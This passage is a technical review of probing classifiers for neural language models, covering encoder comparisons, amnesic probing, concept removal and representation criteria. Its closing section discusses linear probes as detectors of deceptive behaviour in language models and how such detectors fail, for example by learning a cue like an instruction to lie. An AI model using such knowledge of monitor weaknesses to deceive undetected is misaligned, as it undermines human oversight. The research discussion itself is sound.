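A linear probe can fit most random labelings of up to about twice as many points as the embedding has dimensions, which is about 600 points for 300 dimensions and 8,200 for 4,096. With 2,000 training sentences, a linear probe on a 4,096-dimensional embedding can fit almost any labels. With 100,000 sentences, it has to find patterns that hold more generally, and the extra dimensions are more likely to help, so large embeddings should gain the most from large training sets.

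Even dimensions without new information can help. Kunz and Kuhlmann joined ELMo's context-free word vectors to exact copies of themselves. With up to 2,048 training examples, the doubled vectors beat ELMo's first layer at predicting dependency labels, which the original vectors never did. With all the training data, the original and doubled vectors scored 72.7 and 72.9 per cent, far below the first layer's 85.7. The likely reason is faster training. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are a hidden unit's weights for the vector $x$ and its copy, the unit receives

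$$w_1 \cdot x + w_2 \cdot x = (w_1 + w_2) \cdot x$$

Each training step changes both sets of weights, so their sum moves about twice as far.

Rescaling the vectors can also change a ranking. In 2019, Eger and colleagues compared nine embeddings by how well the angles between sentence vectors matched human ratings of similarity. The correlations ranged from 0.41 for averaged GloVe vectors to 0.70 for the Universal Sentence Encoder. After they standardised every dimension and gave all the vectors the same norm, the range shrank to 0.62 to 0.71, and Sent2Vec ranked first.

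### Seven encoders and 24 ways to probe them

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, tested how far the ranking of encoders depends on the probe. They ran seven encoders on nine English tasks, using every combination of four classifiers and six training-set sizes from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. The classifiers were logistic regression, an MLP, a random forest (in which many decision trees vote) and naive Bayes (which treats each dimension as independent evidence).

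Let $c_i(s)$ be the list of the seven encoders' scores on task $i$ with classifier $c$ and training size $s$. The agreement between two set-ups is the average correlation $\rho$ of these lists over the $n$ tasks:

$$\mathrm{sim}_{c,d}(s,t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho\big(c_i(s),\, d_i(t)\big)$$

| Set-ups compared | Average agreement | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, different sizes | 0.81 | 0.50 |
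| MLP, different sizes | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Naive Bayes, different sizes | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Logistic regression and MLP | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression and random forest | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression and naive Bayes | 0.20 | −0.06 |

Encoder rankings were least stable with 2,000 or 100,000 training sentences and most stable with 10,000 or 20,000. The standard size for the tasks by Conneau and colleagues is 100,000.

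These figures probably understate the agreement. Eger and colleagues counted a correlation as zero if its p-value was above 0.2. With only seven encoders, this sets every correlation between about −0.55 and 0.55 to zero, including those that show moderate agreement. Some of the instability may also come from differences in vector size, which ranged from 300 to 4,096 dimensions. Two of the three researchers had recommended using vectors of equal size the year before.

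Class balance mattered for some tasks. Eger and colleagues changed four two-class tasks so that one class was five or ten times as common as the other, and compared the encoders' scores with those on balanced data. The two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for swapped neighbours and subject-verb agreement, but at zero for subject number and voice. They still described balance as less critical than the classifier and training size, and left it out of the main experiment.

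The choice of encoders can also reverse a conclusion. Conneau and colleagues found that word content best predicts downstream scores. When Eger and colleagues used published results for 11 other encoders, word content was the worst predictor, with an average correlation of 0.04, and sentence length was the best, with 0.83.

### From English to Turkish, Russian and Georgian

For Turkish, Russian and Georgian, Eger and colleagues used logistic regression and about 10,000 sentences per task where they had enough data. On most tasks, the encoders' scores in English had little or no correlation with their scores in the other languages. Only the task of detecting swapped neighbouring words gave positive correlations for every pair of languages. Scores in Turkish, Russian and Georgian agreed better with each other than with scores in English, which has little inflection and a fairly fixed word order.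 They concluded that English results do not transfer to other languages.

This contradicted a 2019 study by Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska, who found that English and Polish results mostly agreed. They took their sentences from a collection of translations and used equally large datasets for both languages. The datasets in the 2020 study were less alike. In Turkish, the most common class was five times as frequent as the rarest for subject number and six times as frequent for voice. These were the two tasks on which imbalance had removed the correlation in English. One Turkish task had only 1,642 sentences. Part of the difference between the languages may therefore come from the datasets.

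### How exposed the early comparisons were

Adi and colleagues avoided the size problem in their main comparison by using equal sizes, and their control experiments exposed some of the confounds in their tasks. However, their length classes were unbalanced, with almost five times as many test sentences in the largest class as in the smallest. They also reported results for only one type of probe and one training-set size.

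Ettinger and colleagues' 2018 study was the best protected against confounded sentences, because they generated every sentence with a program. Their averaged word vectors were also large enough to remove much of the usual disadvantage in size.

Conneau and colleagues balanced the classes and removed many cues, but not the redundancy of ordinary sentences. Their bag-of-vectors average had only 300 dimensions, so some of the gap between its scores and those of the larger encoders may be due to size. Size doesn't affect their comparison of trained and untrained versions of the same encoder. Their training sets were one of the two sizes at which encoder rankings were least stable, although the choice between logistic regression and an MLP made little difference to most of their scores.

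The studies that tagged single words in translation encoders are the most vulnerable to these confounds, because their probes could use both words repeated from the training data and traces of neighbouring words. Bisazza and Tump removed the repeated words, but not the traces of neighbouring words. A probe could label "arbres" in "les arbres sont hauts" as plural because the noun's vector contains traces of "les", which also accompanies plural nouns in the training data. Bisazza and Tump's results still show that the encoder carries information from the context into the noun's vector, but not that it has combined this information into a representation of number.

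### Rules for a fairer test

In 2019, Eger and colleagues recommended comparing embeddings of the same size, reporting results for at least logistic regression and an MLP, and deciding separately for each encoder and task whether to normalise the vectors. Wieting and Kiela had also asked that the encoders being compared use the same word vectors and classifier settings. These rules are easy to follow, since a random projection can enlarge a small embedding with almost no computation.

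In 2020, Eger and colleagues recommended logistic regression with about 10,000 training sentences, because its rankings came closest to those that most other set-ups supported. They also advised testing in several languages and warned that their "region of stability" is not a "region of truth". The majority ranking depends on which classifiers are included. Logistic regression and the MLP usually agree with each other and made up half of the set-ups, so the majority could favour their rankings over those of naive Bayes even if theirs were wrong.

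The test-data filter that Ray Choudhury and Kalra used is simple to apply to existing datasets, though they did not propose an automatic way to find other biases. Using different words in the training and test data from the start, as Conneau and colleagues did, also prevents the probe from relying on memorised words.

Kunz and Kuhlmann advised against relying on a single restricted probe. They recommended plotting accuracy as the probe or its training set shrinks, testing whether differences are significant, and examining the errors. They argued that even then, the results only show how easily a probe can learn the task from the features in the vectors.

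## Whether the network uses what the classifier finds, 2020 onwards

Even a good probe on a fair test set shows only that a property is decodable. Many of the early studies were meant to explain how a network translates or adds numbers, which requires identifying the properties its output depends on. The most consequential assumption of the early work was that the output depends on the properties a probe can decode.

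Some researchers assumed that a network uses what a probe finds, and others avoided that assumption. Hupkes and colleagues concluded from high probe scores that their arithmetic network's strategy "roughly approximates" the cumulative one. Alain and Bengio claimed only to have measured how easily a linear classifier can use a layer. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the strong form of the assumption, that a model represents a property "if and only if" a probe can consistently predict it. Giulianelli and colleagues tested the assumption in 2018 by using a probe's gradient to change an LSTM's states, but most direct tests date from 2020 and later.

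### Training data in which tense cannot help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested the assumption that a network uses the properties a probe finds in it. They trained the kinds of sentence encoder used in the early studies on a task for which a property was useless, then checked whether a probe still found that property.

The main task was entailment, which means deciding whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Ravichander and colleagues kept the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Because tense never varies in this set, it cannot help the network choose between the three answers. They made a second set in which all the subjects are singular (102,452 pairs) and a third in which all the direct objects are singular (43,178 pairs). For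 comparison, they trained the same encoders on random samples of the full data, equal in size to each set.

They then froze the encoders and trained MLP probes with 200 hidden units on three of the tasks by Conneau and colleagues. Guessing is right half of the time. In each cell, the encoder trained on the random sample comes first and the one trained with a constant property second:

| Probe accuracy, per cent | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
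|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 / 82.2 | 76.6 / 75.7 | 75.5 / 74.4 |
| BiLSTM, average of states | 82.9 / 82.8 | 79.5 / 78.8 | 76.1 / 75.5 |
| BiLSTM, max-pooling | 81.1 / 81.0 | 78.6 / 79.5 | 74.8 / 72.4 |
| BiLSTM, last state | 80.4 / 78.4 | 81.5 / 78.9 | 72.7 / 72.8 |

Making the property useless in training lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.8 points on average. A researcher could not tell from the scores alone which encoders could have benefited from it.

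The control was imperfect because a parser supplied the labels, which matched those of Conneau and colleagues only 88 to 89 per cent of the time. Some sentences in the "past tense" set were therefore probably in the present. But in 11 of 12 comparisons, the networks trained on the restricted sets did slightly better than the others on test pairs with the same restriction, so keeping the property constant in training evidently did not hurt their performance.

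The word vectors explain most of the result. All the encoders started from GloVe vectors, which distinguish "walks" from "walked" before any training on entailment. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors and trained on the full data, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 83.7 to 60.1 per cent for the summed vectors and from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent for the averaged BiLSTM. They concluded that a probe on such an encoder measures the combined results of the task that produced the word vectors and the training task under study.

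They then repeated the controlled comparison with random starting vectors. The probes' scores on tense were again almost equal, at 61 to 64 per cent for the random samples and 61 to 63 for the past-tense data, and both were above chance. It is less clear that the encoders learned anything about tense in training, because the comparison has no untrained encoder. Even an untrained network keeps traces of the other verbs in a sentence, which can reveal its tense.

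### A letter inserted at random

To find out when a network keeps information it does not need, Ravichander and colleagues built an artificial task. The two inputs are strings of up to 30 letters, and the second "follows" from the first if both begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. For example, "ba" follows from "b" but "ab" does not. They then inserted the letter *c* somewhere after the first letter, according to one of four rules:

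- at random, in half of the strings
- in every first string that begins with *a*, which is unrelated to the answer
- in both kinds of string whenever they begin with *a*, which gives part of the answer
- in both strings whenever the second follows from the first, which gives the whole answer

A BiLSTM learned the task from 20,000 training pairs. A probe then used the BiLSTM's embedding of a string to predict whether the string contained a *c*. The probe did considerably better than chance under all four rules, including the first, where the letter is noise.

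This is less surprising given that the untrained encoders of 2018 already carried traces of their whole input, and training does not reward a network for removing the traces it doesn't need. The probe recovered less about the letter *c* from networks with fewer hidden units, although these networks were just as good at the main task. Larger probes did not reliably score higher.

Ravichander and colleagues concluded that researchers should not use probes to identify the information a model relies on. They considered a low score more meaningful than a high one, presumably because a network cannot use information it lacks. But a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing. Their results show that a probe for tense would score about the same whether or not the encoders ignored tense, so the results are not evidence that encoders trained on ordinary entailment data ignore it.

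### Removing a property from BERT

A more direct test is to remove the property from a trained network and see whether its output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, ran this test on BERT's word predictions.

For a property with two values, a linear probe has one weight vector $w$, and the removal step subtracts the part of the state $h$ that lies along it:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

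Afterwards $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so this probe can no longer distinguish the two values. A new probe may still succeed by using another direction. The procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, therefore repeats the step:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the states.
2. Project the states so that this probe's output is constant.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states and project again.
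4. Stop when a new probe is within one point of always guessing the most common class.

Any large change to the states might harm the network, whatever information it removes. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. They counted a property as used only if removing it did more harm than this. The first experiment changed the states after BERT's last layer, with the word to be predicted visible in the input, so that BERT was right 94 per cent of the time before any removal:

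| Property | Constant guess, per cent | Probe accuracy, per cent | Directions removed | Words right after random removal, per cent | Words right after removing the property, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
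| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of a property that a probe can decode but the network apparently doesn't use. The probe found them far more often than guessing would, yet word prediction improved slightly when they were removed. The network does appear to use part of speech in 12 classes, since removing it lowered word prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than 5.

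The drop of 87 points for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it seems. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's states leaves only 30, and the random control alone caused a drop of 82 points.

Elazar and colleagues also compared the loss of accuracy across types of word. In a second experiment they hid the word to be predicted, which lowered BERT's accuracy before any removal to 57 per cent. Removing the directions for the 12 parts of speech then reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78 to 4 per cent and on determiners from 82 to 17, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. BERT began to put content words where function words belong, such as "rotate" for "and" or "final" for "a". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, the number that BERT replaced with a noun or verb rose from 200 to 3,982. This is what one would expect if the removed directions carried part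 of speech.

### How closely probe accuracy tracks use

Elazar and colleagues reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for word prediction. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction, calculated from the first experiment, is −0.09 (p = 0.87). The finding became a widely cited reason to distrust probes.

The correlation rests on only six properties, so even a value of 0.8 would not have been statistically significant. The raw loss also depends on how many directions the procedure removes, which is why Elazar and colleagues introduced the random control. Subtracting the loss from random removal moves dependency labels from first place to fourth and raises the rank correlation to about 0.6. With the words hidden, the same calculation gives about 0.3. Neither value is significant, so the experiment does not establish how strong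 the relation is. The individual cases are more informative, because a single property, such as the start of a phrase, is enough to show that high probe accuracy does not guarantee that the network uses the property.

A probe's accuracy at a layer is also a poor guide to how much the network depends on the property there. When the words were hidden, probes predicted part of speech accurately only from BERT's last layers, but removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and in layer 12. Probes scored above 80 per cent in every layer when the words were visible, yet removing part of speech did the most harm in layer 11, with a loss of 41 points. Removing phrase boundaries did the most harm in the middle layers when the words were hidden, so the null result for the last layer doesn't mean that BERT never uses them.

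Removing information from a network's state shows at most that the network needs it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with activation patching, which copies in part of the state from a run on another input to test whether the information is sufficient to produce a certain behaviour. The survey also says that amnesic probing assumes that the property is decodable and that some procedure can remove it without removing anything else. Critics have focused on the second assumption.

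### A classifier that never used the property

If the direction a probe finds encodes anything besides the property, a drop in performance after removing that direction is not evidence that the network uses the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can pick up other features even when the property has its own dimensions that predict it perfectly.

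A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that a state consists of two numbers $(p, g)$, where the sign of $p$ gives a person's profession and the sign of $g$ gives the person's gender. The network predicts profession from $p$ alone and never uses $g$. There are four people:

| State $(p, g)$ | Profession | Gender | State after removing the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | + | + | (0, 0) |
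| (−1, −1) | − | − | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 3) | − | + | (−2, 2) |
| (1, −3) | + | − | (2, −2) |

A probe for gender could classify every example correctly using either $g$ alone or the sum $p + g$. The points nearest the boundary are at a distance of 1 if the probe uses $g$, and $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, if it uses the sum. Training that maximises this margin therefore produces a probe that uses the sum, and logistic regression approaches the same direction if it runs long enough on separable data. The probe then gives half of its weight to profession, although this doesn't make it any more accurate.

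Removing the probe's direction makes the network worse at predicting profession. For the first two people $p$ becomes 0, so the network can only guess. Under amnesic probing, this loss would count as a sign that the network uses gender. In a second round, a new probe separates the remaining two people by gender, and removing its direction reduces every state to zero.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed this in trained networks. They built classifiers that could not have learned to use a property, because all their training examples had the same value of it. In one, the task was to detect contradictions and the property was the presence of a negation word. Repeated projection should not have affected these classifiers, but it reduced the contradiction classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the property and the answer were correlated in the data used for removal. The accuracy of classifiers for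 tweets, with the author's gender or race as the property, fell below 60 per cent.

Stopping the procedure early did not solve the problem. On an artificial task in which the property and the answer agreed in 80 per cent of the examples, accuracy began to drop after several rounds of projection. At that point, changing the property in the input changed the classifier's output probability by about 25 per cent, a larger effect than before the procedure began. The projections had mixed the property into features that the classifier did use.

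Elazar and colleagues' random control would probably not catch such errors, because removing a few random directions from a large space barely affects the features that matter for the task. Their second control might catch them. They gave the network the true labels of the removed property and retrained its output layer. If the removal destroyed only that property, performance should recover. Performance recovered for the 12 parts of speech, with 97 per cent of words right, but reached only 74 per cent for dependency labels, which Elazar and colleagues took as a sign that other features had been removed too. Kumar and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against studies that report only the drop in performance after removal.

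More precise methods of removal also help. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found that repeated projection makes random changes to the states, and that mean projection and LEACE are better targeted. Mean projection removes the direction between the average states of the two classes. In the example, these averages are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the method removes $g$. It leaves $p$ untouched because each gender has one person of each profession. If profession and gender were correlated across the dataset, the line between the averages would also run partly along $p$.

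### Traces that a linear probe misses

The opposite error is also possible if a removal method deletes only what linear probes can find. The network may continue to use the rest, so unchanged performance is weak evidence that the property is unused. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this when they removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible. Probes on the later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower than normal.

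Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, compared probes with what they call indicator tasks, which measure a property directly from the distances between vectors, without training a classifier. They took BERT's vectors for words that are not explicitly about men or women and labelled the most biased ones as masculine ("captain", "engineer") or feminine ("lipstick", "singer"). They then removed gender with RLACE, a method that looks for the linear directions a probe would need:

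| Measure of gender bias | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, per cent correct | 99.95 | 48.7 |
| Association with words for career or family | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Correlation between a word's bias and that of its neighbours | 0.638 | 0.601 |

The probe could no longer detect the bias, but almost all of it remained on the other two measures. Words that had been biased in the same direction were still close together, even though a linear boundary could no longer separate the two groups.

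The probe's starting score overstates its sensitivity, because Levy and colleagues chose and labelled the words by their position along a single direction, so a linear probe was almost certain to separate them. The scores after removal are more informative. They show that a researcher cannot conclude from a linear probe's failure that the property is gone, although they do not show that BERT uses the remaining traces.

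### What it takes to represent a property

Philosophers have long distinguished carrying information from representing something. Smoke carries information about fire, but few people would say it represents fire. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that probes are still relevant because, on informational theories, representing something is largely a matter of carrying information about it, which probes can detect. On one well-known account, however, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. This complicates informational theories because a representation can be wrong.

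Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria that a pattern of states must meet to represent a property $Z$:

- Information: the states bear information about $Z$.
- Use: the system uses this information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for a state to get $Z$ wrong.

A successful probe establishes only the first. For the second, Harding requires an intervention $a$ that changes the state $h$ in two ways at once. It must make every plausible probe $g_Z$ for the property less certain, and it must leave the predictions of probes $g_Y$ for other properties almost the same. With $H$ for the uncertainty of a prediction, the conditions are

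$$H\big(g_Z(a(h))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(g_Y(h)\,\|\,g_Y(a(h))\big) \approx 0$$

The network uses the information if its output gets worse under such an intervention. The second condition guards against false positives. Suppose BERT has to fill in the verb in "the man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". If an intervention on number makes the two forms equally likely, this doesn't prove that BERT uses the number of the nouns, because the intervention may also have disrupted BERT's analysis of the sentence's structure, which alone could have caused the error.

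Testing the third criterion requires a different intervention, one that moves the probes' predictions towards the true value. Harding's example is "John danced waltzes across the room". If BERT classifies this sentence as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb, then changing the state so that the probes predict a noun should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical. The 2018 gradient intervention was close to such a test, but it used only one probe for each state.

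By these criteria, repeated projection removes both too little and too much. It targets only linear probes, so a non-linear probe may still find the property. It also does nothing to protect other properties, and it makes the probes completely uncertain when a small increase in uncertainty would be enough. Harding still thought it could give coarse evidence of whether the network uses a property.

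The criteria also clarify why the dispute over probe selection matters. A probe stands in for the way the rest of the network might read the state, so a probe that succeeds by memorising words is unsuitable if the network doesn't work that way. On this view, controls such as selectivity help narrow down the plausible ways of reading the state, though Harding left open how to specify them all. Researchers also can't test every other property, so in practice whether a state represents something becomes a matter of degree.

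*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's verdicts hold only for a particular task, which makes them less general and so less useful as explanations. It also drops the criterion of misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. The first objection is partly persuasive for language models, which handle many tasks with the same states. However, the results from BERT suggest that it is hard to avoid tying verdicts to a task, because the same property mattered in different layers depending on whether the word was visible.

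### The same dispute about brain scans

Neuroscientists debated whether the brain uses the information a classifier finds in it before the same question arose for artificial networks. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) traces the method to brain research from 2003 on, in which scientists trained classifiers to tell from a brain scan what a person was looking at. Several groups later applied the method to artificial networks.

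Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, called the key inference the "decoder's dictum". It holds that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. They argued that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what information a classifier is using.

Their best example is motion. Most cells in the visual area MT respond to the direction of movement, compared with fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex (V1). Yet in one study, a classifier identified motion with 86 per cent accuracy from scans of V1 and 65 per cent from scans of MT. A response bias in the early visual areas seems to explain the difference. A classifier's failure is an equally unreliable guide to what a brain region represents. In one region of the macaque brain, scientists could not decode the identity of a face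 from scans, although recordings from single cells showed that the region represents it strongly.

Defenders of the dictum replied that linear classifiers are safe because a neuron could in principle do the same calculation. Ritchie and colleagues answered that even a linear classifier is "greedy" and will use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* makes a related point with a simulation that decodes the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. The two systems represent numbers differently, but a regular relation between them is enough for decoding to work.

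Decoding results are better evidence that a brain or network uses the information when they correlate with behaviour. In one study, researchers could decode the category of a shape from one brain region only when people went on to answer correctly, but from another region whether or not they did. Giulianelli and colleagues found a similar difference between sentences that their LSTM got right and wrong. Ritchie and colleagues considered such correlations valuable evidence but not proof, because a region can carry information that correlates with behaviour but is in a format that later regions cannot use.

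Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), who work on brain decoding, define a pattern of activity as representing something if its function is to convey information about it to later regions, which use that information to produce successful behaviour. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) quotes their warning that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of the brain's computation.

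The comparison with brain scans has limits. Scans are hard to interpret partly because each measurement averages over a piece of tissue more than two millimetres wide, whereas a researcher can read every unit of an artificial network exactly. In both fields, a linear classifier can find information that the brain or network doesn't use. This is much easier to check in a network, because a researcher can change the units and rerun the same input.

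### Probes as detectors

All these objections concern explanation. Someone who only wants to detect a property can reply that it doesn't matter whether the network uses the property, as long as the probe keeps finding it in new data. Ritchie and colleagues pointed to devices that decode people's brain activity to let them move a cursor or an artificial limb. Their engineers make no claims about what the brain represents. Ravichander and colleagues also saw a legitimate use for probes when people use sentence embeddings for other tasks, since they then only need to know what the embeddings contain.

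Researchers have also used classifiers this way on large language models. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) applies them to deceptive behaviour, and the classifier for true statements in Llama-3-8B is a detector of the same type. Running a linear probe takes little compute because it needs only one weighted sum of a state that the model has already computed.

Accuracy on a balanced test set says little about how such a detector would perform in service. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are deceptive, $t$ the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags, and $f$ the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged answers that are really deceptive is

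$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, and a probe flags 95 per cent of the deceptive answers and 1 per cent of the honest ones, only about 9 per cent of the flagged answers will be deceptive. The probe may still be useful as a first filter before a slower check, but not for deciding on its own whether an answer is deceptive.

The harder requirement is that a probe stay accurate when the data change, and the objections about explanation apply here too. If all the deceptive answers in the training data follow an instruction to lie, a probe may learn to recognise the instruction. It would do well on similar test data but miss a model that deceives without being told to. In the example of profession and gender, the probe that used the sum $p + g$ was right about all four people. For a new person with the state (−2, 1), $g$ is positive but the sum is −1,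 so this probe would get the person's gender wrong, while a probe on $g$ alone would get it right.

Kumar and colleagues proposed a test that suits detectors as well as removal methods. One sets aside the examples in which the usual correlation fails, such as contradictions without a negation word, and measures accuracy on these alone. The result is then compared with that of a clean classifier, whose training data did not contain the correlation:

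$$\psi = \left| 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier on these examples}}{\text{accuracy of a clean classifier on them}} \right|$$

A score of 0 means the classifier does as well as the clean one. During repeated projection on the artificial task, the score of the probe for the unwanted, gender-type property rose almost to 1, meaning it misclassified nearly all the exceptions. Its overall accuracy could hide these errors, because exceptions are rare when the correlation is strong. Even a detector that passes the test has been checked only against the correlations that someone thought to look for.
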